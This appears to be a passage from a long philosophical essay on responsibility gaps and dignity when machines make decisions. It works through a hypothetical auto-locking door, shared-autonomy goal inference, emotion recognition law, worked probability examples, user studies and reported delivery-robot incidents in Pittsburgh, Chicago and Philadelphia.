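Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no learning machine is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people and machines share tasks and affect each other, so it is hard to link an outcome to one person. A Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing nearly 200 people.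 A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. In a true responsibility gap, by contrast, an investigator could learn everything about the case and still find nobody to blame.

### Answering for a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the case of a driver with epilepsy against Matthias. A driver who knows he might have a seizure but drives anyway is responsible if he has one and injures a cyclist, even though he could not prevent the accident once he had lost control of the car. The chapter adds that an officer who gives a child soldier a gun is responsible if the child kills civilians, although the officer did not control where the child aimed.

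On this account, a person is responsible for a harm if she helped to cause it, was able to weigh up the decision, and knew or should have known what might happen. She need not have foreseen the particular accident. The housing provider could not have known that the system would lock in this resident on this night, but anybody who connects a lock to software that guesses who is confused should know that the system will sometimes lock in the wrong person.

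Matthias allows for part of this reply in a footnote. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The seller's responsibility is the more useful point for the resident. She can ask the provider why it put a learning system in charge of her front door, and the provider cannot say it had no alternative, since it could have fitted a handle on the inside. Matthias's excuse is stronger for the lifts, because a simpler program might run all sixteen badly.

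The handbook chapter treats the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious person to hold responsible. This is ambiguous in a housing block, where the resident uses the door every day and a careless reading would make her responsible for her own confinement. Verbeek remarks that it is often unclear who the user of an ambient system is. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever chose to expose her to the risk. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) similarly places the burden on the businesses that deploy AI systems, especially as federal regulation retreats.

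The chapter accepts that harm nobody could have foreseen may still leave a gap in responsibility, and that people are less responsible when they rely on a machine's information. If a manufacturing fault leads a drone to the wrong man, the soldier who orders it to fire is less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol. A housing provider could likewise claim to be less responsible if the supplier had exaggerated the system's accuracy, though the supplier would then bear more of the responsibility.

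The resident may want more than someone to blame. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, sees no gap in culpability but does see gaps in accountability, which includes being able to explain what happened, and in active responsibility, which means taking care to prevent harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that people may struggle to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. The provider may be fully to blame for installing the door system and still not know why it classed her as confused.

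Even if there really were nobody to blame, the two purposes of blame considered in the handbook chapter might be served in other ways. One is to prevent a repetition, which a programmer may be able to do by repairing the software. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity by marking what happened as a wrong, and the chapter questions whether only punishment can do this. The provider could instead send somebody to tell the resident that it should never have locked her in. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. The resident's case partly supports them, because the provider clearly owes her an explanation even if nobody controlled the bolt that night.

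### Nobody to talk to at the door

People who hold this view can agree with Susienka that a machine cannot bear moral weight, and that the manager who bought the system decided about residents in general, not about this woman in particular. Verbeek asks whether we want to be people who leave older people to talk to the walls, which is close to Susienka's worry about what becomes of those who hand over their decisions.

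Birhane and van Dijk can accept most of the freedom view too. They identify a company that holds the power and profits from it, which is what the argument about domination requires. They have more trouble with Blunt's example of a dead legislator whose automatons go on enforcing apartheid. The legislator is to blame, but that does not explain why the people under the system are still unfree after his death.

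People who hold this view don't have to reject good machines. The Tilburg drivers liked theirs, and Birhane and van Dijk believe that technology can serve people well. But they would give people the credit too. On this view, a reminder robot accepts a patient's refusal because the Andersons and the ethicists they consulted thought the refusal should count.

The view does not explain why it matters that the resident had nobody to talk to. A porter may also be carrying out a manager's policy, but she can tell him that she only wants some air, and he can telephone the manager. At the automatic door, the people responsible for her situation are asleep, and she may not know who they are. Somebody chose not to provide an intercom, and under this view that person can be blamed for its absence. But explaining why she had a claim to a hearing at that moment requires ideas from the other views. If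 the manager came to see her at nine in the morning, accepted all the blame, paid her compensation and had the software removed, she could still reasonably reply that she had needed him at two.

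## The user's state of mind

If the manager had been at the door at two, he would probably have first asked the resident where she was going. Her answer would have mattered, because how others should treat a person often depends on what she intends, understands or feels. The door system instead acted on a guess about her state of mind. People disagree about whether a machine's guess can ever be good enough and whether it needs to guess at all.

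### Desert, consent and excuse

Suppose a man in a care home swings his arm and hits a nurse on the shoulder. He may have meant to hurt her, had a muscle spasm, or been falling and reached for something to hold. A camera could record the same movement each time, but the first would be an assault, the second an accident and the third a sign that he needed help. If a robot restrained him after a spasm, he could complain that he had done nothing to deserve it. If it restrained him as he fell, it would also have failed to help him. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. Criminal law makes a similar distinction, since for most serious offences a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind as well as an act.

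Excuses depend on state of mind too. A visitor who gets out of the lift on the wrong floor and tries somebody's door handle moves just as a burglar would. His mistake excuses him, so a security robot that reported him to the police would treat him in a way he did not deserve. Consent changes what others may do to a person. A robot that lifts a woman out of bed helps her if she has agreed to it but violates her if she has refused. The person must also understand what they are agreeing to, so a nod from someone who misheard the question does not count.

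Some responses don't depend on a person's state of mind. A robot should stop a child who runs towards traffic whatever she is thinking, and an unconscious man has a claim to an ambulance. A front door that opens for anyone who turns the handle from the inside needs no information about that person, whereas one that opens only for lucid residents needs a way to tell who is lucid. Designers can therefore often reduce how much a machine must know by having it yield to people. This does not always work, since even the Andersons' reminder robot, which never forces anyone, has to judge whether a refusal is autonomous.

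Porters cannot read minds either. They judge by words, faces and what they know of the person, and they make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand certainty from a machine. A fairer test is how good its inferences are and what happens to the person when they are wrong.

### How an assistive robot infers a goal

Engineers have made the most progress on a modest version of the problem, working out which object someone wants to reach. A person with a severe motor impairment may steer a robot arm with a two-axis joystick, a switch worked by sipping and puffing, an eye tracker or brain signals, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). These inputs are too limited and noisy to direct every part of the arm, so in "shared autonomy" software infers the person's goal and supplies part of the movement.

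Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, infer the goal with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible goal as the user's inputs arrive:

P(goal | inputs) = P(inputs | goal) × P(goal) / Σ [P(inputs | g) × P(g)]

The denominator sums over every goal *g* on the robot's list. Suppose a glass and a bowl are equally likely to be the user's goal at first. She pushes the joystick left with probability 0.8 if she wants the glass and 0.4 if she wants the bowl. One push to the left raises the probability that she wants the glass from 0.5 to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.8.

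The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 have to come from a model of the user. Javdani and colleagues assume that she moves fairly efficiently, so a series of inputs becomes exponentially less likely the less efficient it is as a way to reach the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) also treats the user as roughly rational. It includes a number for how closely she follows the best route and calibrates the model on 1,968 recorded cursor movements whose goals were known.

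The software then has to combine its own action with the user's. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) gives the standard formula:

command = (1 − β) × user's input + β × robot's action

The weight β depends on how confident the prediction is. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the robot does.

Many systems give no help until they can single out one goal. Javdani and colleagues tested such a system on users who were guiding a fork towards bites of food. It helped only 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. Their own system turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites at once, which helped whichever bite the user wanted. The same approach could work in a housing block. If the door opened and the night staff received a message, the response would suit a confused resident fairly well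 and a lucid one would lose only some privacy, so the system would not have to decide whether the resident was confused.

Javdani and colleagues also count only the user's own inputs as evidence of what the user wants. If the robot counted the arm's movements too, it could push the arm towards the glass and then treat that movement as further evidence that she wanted the glass. A door system makes a similar mistake if it keeps a resident in and then treats her rattling of the handle as a sign of confusion.

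The method can fail badly when the real goal is missing from the list. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a test in which a user wanted to open a drawer, but the software's list contained only a notepad and some tape. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the software assigned more and more of it to the notepad, which lay next to the drawer. When the user steered away from the notepad, the robot got stuck between conflicting commands. A door system whose list contains only "wandering" and "going for a walk" would misclassify a resident who is hurrying out because she has heard a cry in the street.

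*GUIDER* (2026) describes one remedy, an earlier system that monitors whether any intention it can recognize explains what the user is doing and returns control to her when its confidence drops. Other systems instead take more control when a user is slow or gives erratic commands. That may help somebody with a tremor, but a user who is resisting the robot also gives erratic commands, and such a system would give her less control.

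Users often cannot tell which goal the robot has inferred. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), they keep steering after the robot has identified the right goal, and they notice a wrong one only when the arm has moved well off course. The paper proposes movements that make the inferred goal obvious. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) instead shows the user the likely goals in augmented reality and uses a wristband to signal when the robot needs more guidance.

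The arm's user has several advantages over the resident at the door. She chose to use the robot, she has few possible goals, and she can correct it immediately with the joystick. A wrong guess usually means a few lost seconds or a spilled drink. The software also has a much narrower task. It has to infer that she wants the glass, but not whether she is afraid or understands that the glass contains somebody else's medicine.

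### Reading emotion from a face

Emotions are harder to infer than goals. The best-known review of the evidence, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, 2019), examined whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, so software that looks for scowls would miss most anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The way people express an emotion varies between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation.

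Faces carry some information, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. The review predates current software, but even better software cannot extract information that a scowl does not contain. A porter who sees a resident frown at the door may also see that she is struggling with a heavy bag, and a machine would need to detect and interpret such context too.

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act (2024) repeats the main criticisms by calling emotion recognition systems unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system may detect that a pilot is getting tired. A system may also detect a smile, as long as it does not infer an emotion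 from it. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

The ban would protect the housing block's night staff, because the building is their workplace, but it probably would not protect a resident in her own home. It is also unclear whether confusion counts as an emotion under the Act, because the Act's examples, such as happiness and shame, do not include it. Yet one of the Act's reasons for the ban is the imbalance of power at work and in education, and a frail resident may depend on her housing provider at least as much as an employee depends on an employer.

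### Calculating whether to lock the door

Even a detector that is usually right can be a poor reason to confine someone. Suppose one in ten people who try to leave the housing block at night is confused, and the detector is right 90% of the time about confused and lucid people alike. These figures are invented, but they show how such a system would reason. Among 100 people who try to leave, the numbers would be:

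| | Confused | Lucid | Probability of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tries to leave | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Those the detector flags | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Those flagged who then answer coherently | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

The detector flags nine of the ten confused people and wrongly flags nine of the 90 lucid ones. A flagged person is therefore as likely to be lucid as confused, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten. This is because there are nine times as many lucid people as confused ones, so a tenth of the lucid people is the same number as nine tenths of the confused.

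The system also needs a rule for acting on *p*, the probability that she is confused. Suppose letting a confused person out is four times as bad as holding a lucid one. Opening the door then has an expected harm of 4*p*, and locking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Locking does less expected harm when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.2. If *p* is 0.5, the expected harm is 2 for opening and 0.5 for locking, so the system keeps the door locked.

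Suppose a voice first asks her where she is going. A lucid person gives a coherent answer with probability 0.9 and a confused person with probability 0.1, regardless of what the detector found. Among the nine lucid and nine confused people it flagged, an average of 8.1 lucid people and 0.9 confused people would answer coherently. A coherent answer therefore lowers the probability of confusion to 0.9/9, or 0.1. This is below 0.2, so the door opens.

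Asking the question also improves the overall result by the system's own measure, even though nearly one more confused person goes out at night on average. Without the question, the rule holds nine lucid people and lets out the one confused person whom the detector missed, for a total penalty of 9 + 4 = 13. When the system asks, the rule holds an average of only 0.9 lucid people but lets out 1.9 confused ones, for a total penalty of 0.9 + 7.6 = 8.5.

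The result assumes that the resident's answer is independent of the detector's error. A lucid resident who has had a stroke might walk unsteadily and speak unclearly, so the detector and the question could both wrongly indicate that she is not lucid. If the two were always wrong together, her answer would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.5.

The decision also depends on who else lives in the building. If only one night-time leaver in 100 were confused, a flagged person would be confused with probability 0.08, and the door would open without a question. Different neighbours would therefore be enough to keep the same woman, walking in the same way, locked in. The decision depends just as much on the factor of four. A provider that feared lawsuits might treat letting a confused person leave as 20 times as bad as holding a lucid one, which would lower the threshold to 1/21,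 or about 0.05. The resident would then stay locked in however sensibly she answered.

People who think she is owed a decision by someone who can recognise her may accept all the arithmetic. They object to letting a threshold determine whether the door opens, with nobody endorsing the result for her in particular. They also would not count the question as a hearing, because the system uses her answer only as further evidence about which group she belongs to.

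Those who see the wrong as a loss of freedom object to an earlier step, where the calculation includes locking her in as an option and weights her liberty at a quarter of the harm on the other side. A lucid woman should not have to pass a test to leave her home, and she may refuse to answer because her plans are nobody's business. Under the rule, her silence would count as a sign of confusion.

Defenders of machine decisions can accept this kind of reasoning but would want evidence for the figures. Huq would ask whether half of the flagged people are confused. The Andersons would replace the lock with a call to staff. People who think the humans behind the machine make its decisions would ask who chose the factor of four, and whether that person would defend it to the resident.

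### What better guesses would cost her

A more accurate detector would prevent many of these mistakes. If it were right 99% of the time, it would flag 9.9 confused people and 0.9 lucid ones, so a flagged person would be confused with probability 0.92. The better detector and the question help lucid residents equally, since each reduces the number held from nine to 0.9. The detector is safer for confused residents, because it lets out 0.1 of them on average, compared with 1.9 when the question is used.

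To become that accurate, the system would probably have to learn how each resident usually walks, speaks and sleeps, and perhaps what medicine she takes. *Should my robot know what's best for me?* (Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh, 2021) points out that even a home robot's basic movements depend on constant sensing, which can reveal its user's daily schedule and possibly her health problems. If the robot also adapts to her smoothly, she may not notice how much it collects. A man interviewed for *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) likewise expected a device that orders groceries either to order the wrong things or to "know far more about me than you would like it to".

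A question at the door collects much less information than the detector, and the resident knows that she is giving it. But Javdani and colleagues designed their robot to avoid relying on questions to its user because earlier work had found that this frustrates people. A resident who goes out every night would soon resent having to explain herself. An inside handle that always worked would require neither the detector nor the question, but it wouldn't keep a confused person from going out into the cold.

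### How people experience machine decisions

Huq's suggestion that a machine might spare people humiliation is partly a claim about how it feels when a machine decides about them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city. Each person talked through their reactions while reading 15 invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, set a high insurance premium, frozen a bank account or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight.

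Many participants found the decisions impersonal or undignified. One said sarcastically that an automatic rejection makes you "feel like a valued employee", and another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". The paper's title comes from a participant who objected that statistics didn't account for what the man in the case could actually do. Others were more forgiving. One thought it was right to reject a loan applicant and explain that he would have got the loan with a higher income or a smaller request.

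Interviewers also asked participants whether people deserved the outcomes. Participants tended to say yes if the person could have acted differently, for instance by driving more carefully, and no if the decision depended on sex or place of birth. They thus based their judgments partly on choice and control, which a machine cannot assess from a record of accidents alone. One participant found the question hard to answer because a computer only does what someone tells it to do.

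Binns and colleagues followed the interviews with two online experiments, one with 325 people and one with 65. The experiments measured whether participants understood the decision and thought it fair and deserved, but not whether they thought it treated people with dignity. In preliminary tests, people had found questions about being able to express one's views hard to interpret, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the questions seemed too human to ask about a computer. The study's evidence on indignity therefore comes from the interviews, in which 19 people reacted to bad news about somebody else.

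Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) measured respectful treatment directly in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, an experimental survey about six areas of personnel management. They varied whether a human or an AI made the decision and whether the decision was favourable. People generally felt more respected when a human decided, which counts against Huq's suggestion. But they also felt more respected when the decision went their way, and on some measures they preferred a favourable decision by an AI to an unfavourable one by a human.

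*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes more fully what people think a human adds. Researchers from Google, the market research firm Ipsos and elsewhere held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. Some felt that a decision made without any human involvement devalued the person it was about. Several feared being among the few people an accurate system gets wrong, which a German participant compared to losing at poker with the best hand.

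A British participant who worked in social housing suggested a division of work that would suit the resident's building. A chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but a tenant who says "I can't pay my rent because" should reach a human. Such a tenant wants what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria even if the decision was correct. A few participants preferred a less accurate system in some situations because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn. For a stroke, participants often put accuracy first, and one Finnish participant said that a good explanation is little comfort to someone who has died.

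The participants briefly discussed hypothetical cases and were not reacting to a real event, such as having just failed to open a front door. Some of the systems they discussed had exaggerated trade-offs between accuracy and explanation to provoke debate. Their belief that machines are rigid may also be out of date, since Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might be more flexible.

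### Feeling in control at home and with robots

In *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour and colleagues surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices and then interviewed 15 people who had used such devices. The interviewees liked handing over dull tasks with clear limits, and one compared this to paying bills by direct debit. They were more uneasy about devices that learned how they thought, or that acted on their behalf in ways that could go wrong, such as by contacting other people. They also felt they had to accept all of a device's features or do without it.

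One interviewee described a friend whose mother had early dementia. When the mother left her door open at 11 at night, a sensor alerted the friend's phone, and a neighbour could go and shut the door. He called this "brilliant", and it is better than the housing block's arrangement because the sensor alerted someone instead of locking anyone in. But he didn't mention what the mother thought of it. The interviewees worried about parents using devices to control their teenage children, yet they readily accepted monitoring for older relatives. Seymour and colleagues concede that their participants were independent adults who gave little thought to what older people might object to.

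In trials of shared autonomy, how well people perform can diverge from how much control they feel they have. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports a user study in which people completed tasks faster and with less input when the robot helped towards several possible goals. Yet they gave the system mixed ratings and mentioned a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. The 2017 study compared the same approach with a conventional one on two tasks. Users showed no clear preference when grasping objects, but preferred the more helpful robot for the harder task of feeding. Some people may therefore give up control more willingly when a task is tiring and the robot is clearly useful.

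People also differ in how obedient they want a robot to be. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell had five people lead a robot on an imaginary three-minute planetary mission. One version of the robot always put their commands first. The other could ignore them after two minutes if the team had not yet found a place from which to transmit its data. The participants disagreed about which version they preferred. Five people are far too few to show how common each preference is, but their disagreement suggests that no single level of obedience will suit everyone.

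Researchers still measure the feeling of control mostly by asking people about it. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), participants rate statements such as "I felt I was in control of the robot" and "The robot understood my intentions". Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, warn that such answers are open to bias. Psychologists have less direct measures. One relies on the finding that people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when the action is voluntary. But these measures suit simple acts such as pressing a key and are difficult to adapt to long tasks with a robot arm.

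A user can also feel in control when she is not. If software corrects her movements smoothly enough, she may feel that she guided the fork herself, even though the software did most of the guiding. This hardly matters if she gets the bite she wanted, but it would matter if a care robot guided her back to her room in the same way and she believed she had changed her mind about leaving.

### Feeling degraded and being degraded

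People's reports that machine decisions make them feel like a percentage may not show that the decisions degrade them. Bankins and colleagues found that participants felt more respected when the result was good, so people could miss contempt behind a favourable decision or feel insulted by fair treatment when the decision went against them. People also get used to things. One of Seymour and colleagues' interviewees thought that society might grow to accept advertisements on the fridge door. If it did, surveys would find fewer complaints even though the practice was no more respectful.

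A resident who never learns that the system dismissed her call cannot report how she feels about it. Others, such as people with dementia, cannot easily take part in studies. They are among those most likely to encounter a lock like the one in the housing block, but none of these studies was designed to collect their views on it. A finding about whether most adults mind machine decisions would therefore be weak evidence about the people whose dignity is most at risk.

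The feelings still matter. Severe humiliation is a harm in itself, and it is the first item on Birnbacher's list of what dignity protects people from. Convention also partly determines what an act expresses, as Sparrow argued about killing by robot. If nearly everyone in a society takes an automatic refusal as a sign that they do not matter, a company that knows this and keeps doing it is telling people something about their standing. The evidence for such a convention is weak so far, because many participants in these studies were content to let machines make simple decisions.

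The reasons people gave may be the most useful part of the interviews, because others can check them without measuring anyone's feelings. The man who saw no sense of negotiation was describing the system, and he was right if nothing an applicant says can change the result. A resident who feels degraded by the door may say that she was never asked anything, that her answer would have made no difference, or that she could not find out why the door stayed shut. If she is right about any of these, she has a valid complaint regardless of how she felt.

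## What has happened to people in streets and homes

People have already made complaints like the resident's about real machines, saying that nothing they did had any effect or that they could not find anyone to answer for what happened. If the lack of a human decision is the cause, these problems should occur mainly when a machine acts alone. Incidents with pavement robots, driverless taxis and connected homes provide a rough test. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and company statements, and the companies have an interest in how people see these incidents.

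### Trapped in the road

One Monday in October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, crossed Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) includes her account. She was following a crowd, could not see far ahead, and was already in the road when she noticed a delivery robot standing in the dropped kerb on the other side, about three inches from the edge. She assumed it would move before she got there, but it didn't, and the walk signal was about to end. She drove up the sloping side of the kerb, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. When she turned around, the robot was still there.

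The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which was testing about 25 robots around the campus. Ackerman described the incident on Twitter that afternoon, and the university paused the tests less than two hours later, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*. The next day a Starship spokesman apologised and said that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that the company's map of this crossing was wrong.

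The company and the university responded quickly by their own standards, but much too slowly to help someone in the road with the lights about to change. In The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*, Starship said its footage showed that Ackerman had been able to get onto the pavement. She had never denied this, and had complained about the danger she was in before she got there. Strangers online accused her of whining and of spoiling a good thing for everyone else, and she began to feel unsafe on her own campus. The robots returned four days after the incident. TribLive's *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus Friday* quotes a university statement that people would supervise the new tests and that Starship had changed the routes to leave more space at crossings.

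Starship already employed people who could take over by remote control if a robot got stuck. But this robot was just waiting to cross at the place marked on its map, so the staff could not have known from its progress that something was wrong. Somebody walking beside it would probably have pulled it out of the way. Ackerman had seen people walking with the robots that summer, before the robots began to travel alone. A correct map would also have kept the ramp clear, and it would have worked at every crossing without anybody having to notice a wheelchair.

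The company's explanation covers one crossing, but robots also failed to respond to people elsewhere. Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks* reports that Alisa Grishman, who also uses a wheelchair, once waited behind a Starship robot in a dropped kerb for three cycles of the lights. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user, met a robot in the middle of the pavement on the same Monday as Ackerman and could not get past it. Girma (2020), who travels with a guide dog, stood in front of a delivery robot hoping it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move.

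Pittsburgh officials were worried about wheelchair users, so they required Starship to meet with a local accessibility programme and a neighbourhood organisation before the city issued a permit. Starship said it had tested its robots with several British disability charities. Yet Ackerman found no public notice telling people what the robots were or how to deal with them. Grishman and Tomko wanted companies to involve disabled people while they were still developing the technology, when a wheelchair user could have asked where the robots would wait.

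### Two broken bus shelters

Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. The trial will end in May 2027 unless the council acts. Coco Robotics started in late 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025, and by spring 2026 they had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter. Two days later a Coco robot smashed the glass of another. Nobody was hurt, but someone waiting behind the glass could have been.

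Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass* reports that a person always monitors Coco's robots remotely, while Serve's mostly drive themselves and people step in when necessary. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three of its robot's sensors had failed at once, and that when one fails the others normally make up for it. Coco said that its robot's sensors had difficulty detecting the glass in dull light, and that a remote operator had also decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

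In the Coco crash, a human was in the loop and chose the route. Remote operators depend on what the robot's equipment shows them, and clean glass is hard to see on a screen. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that dirt and snow make a shelter's walls easier to detect in winter, until rain washes them clean. One of his students is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which could help operators detect the walls because sound does not pass through the glass.

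After the crashes, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one, even if the way looks clear. The companies also had to pay for the damage. By the morning after the second crash, both shelters had new glass, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*.

The operator's part in the Coco crash is easy to miss in the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), which describes both robots as autonomous systems responsible for navigation. The entry is AI-generated, and the incident monitor it appears in does not represent the views of the organisation's members. Anyone using such entries to count machine failures that involved no human would wrongly include the Coco crash.

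A few weeks later Serve put an advertisement on the repaired shelter in which the robot apologised for its "dramatic entrance". Birhane and van Dijk object to this kind of talk because it draws attention away from the people responsible. It did little harm here because Kashani also said publicly that the company had made a mistake and took responsibility for it. Someone cut by the glass might have found the joke harder to accept.

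### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

In April 2026 a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a street corner in Philadelphia. She kicked it, and it came at her once or twice more before the lights changed and she could walk away. She had a scratch. Avride, which makes the robots and runs them for Uber Eats, said the robot had been completing a turn.

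The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) describes how Gordon-Washington tried to report the fault because a child or a frail person might be less lucky. The person who took her call at Uber did not seem to know that the company had robots in the city. Avride offered to report the matter to its insurer, although she told them she was not making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the city's parking authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not its robots. A dispatcher on the city's non-emergency line suggested she go to the police. She made about ten calls, which took half a day.

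Pennsylvania's transport department regulates the robots, has an email address for complaints and can withdraw a company's permission to operate. Companies must report incidents to it within 24 hours, and Avride had reported this one. The robots carry a phone number and a QR code that connect people to Avride. But Gordon-Washington had no easy way of knowing about the state's email address, and the officials she spoke to did not know about it either.

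People answered her calls throughout, but none of them knew whose job it was to deal with the robot. This counts against the idea that a person is better off as soon as a human picks up the phone. Of those she reached, only Avride could do anything about the robot, and it treated her report as an insurance matter. Avride later said it had taken steps to make a repetition less likely.

### How often it happens

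Stories like these show what can happen but not how often, because they leave out encounters in which a robot passed somebody without trouble. The figures from Chicago do not settle how often either. The Spokesman-Review reports that Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. Meanwhile, Josh Robertson, a resident, had started a petition to pause the trial until after a public hearing. By 8 December 2025 it had collected more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

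If the robots met ten pedestrians per mile, an invented figure because nobody seems to have counted, they would have had 300,000 encounters over 30,000 miles. The operators' five incidents would then be one in every 60,000 encounters, and the petition's 350 reports would be about one in every 860. The choice of list changes the result by a factor of 70, and neither list is reliable. The operators decide what to report, and they may never hear about a pedestrian who stepped into the road and walked on. The petition's reports come from people who already want a pause, and Robertson has said that some signatories used the form to raise privacy concerns, which are not incidents.

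Injuries can be hard to count because accounts of them can conflict. A 33-year-old man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, and that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said he walked away with no visible marks, but that the company later processed a claim for him.

Opposition is strong in parts of the city. In early 2026 Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, circulated an online survey about letting the robots expand there. Futurism reports that nearly 83% of roughly 500 respondents strongly opposed the expansion, and 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) puts the figure at 83.7% among respondents from the ward. People chose whether to reply, and those annoyed by the robots had the most reason to, so these percentages cannot be applied to residents as a whole. Still, around 400 people cared enough to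 say no, which is a good reason for an alderman to hesitate.

Coco is the only operator in Santa Monica, California, where it has 50 to 100 robots. The official who manages the programme told Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that complaints are rare. Occasionally someone says that a robot treated them "brusquely". The official has no obvious reason to defend the company, but complaints can also be rare because people do not know where to make them. Gordon-Washington's report was the first that Pennsylvania's transport department had officially received, and she thought most people would have given up sooner.

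A video that spread in early September 2026 shows the newest Chicago incident, a fairly harmless one in which a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement where a woman was running. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. The company apologised and said its staff had cleared the robots within minutes. A runner could go around them or wait, but the delay might have mattered more to a wheelchair user who had to get past, which is another reason why an average over all pedestrians would be misleading. Judging the risk to wheelchair users would require counting how often they meet robots and how often they get stuck.

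Operators also argue that people should compare robots with cars. Kashani says each robot delivery saves a car trip. If so, a city that banned the robots might have fewer blocked ramps but more people hit by cars. But without robots, some deliveries would go by bicycle, or customers might collect the food themselves, so the saving is probably smaller than he suggests.

### Who may use the pavement

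Many of Coco's critics ask why its robots are on the pavement at all, and correcting a routing error does not answer that question. The philosopher Michael Nagenborg separates the two issues in a paper that URENIO's *Urban robotics and responsible urban innovation* summarises. He first considers how to design and use a robot responsibly in a city, then asks whether a robot is a good answer to the city's problems, and allows that it may not be. He thinks designers should aim for "cityness", by which he means the desirable qualities of city life. A robot that never bumped into anyone might still make a street worse to walk in if people had to keep stepping aside for it.

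Bennett and colleagues object that delivery robot companies profit from dropped kerbs, which their robots may then block for wheelchair users. American pavements have these ramps because disabled people fought for them, in some protests by hammering at the concrete themselves, and the robots could not cross the street without them. A 2020 Pennsylvania law classes the robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds. When a state representative raised Ackerman's experience at a hearing, she was told that the state hoped local governments would ask operators for suitable plans. But local governments cannot overrule the state's law.

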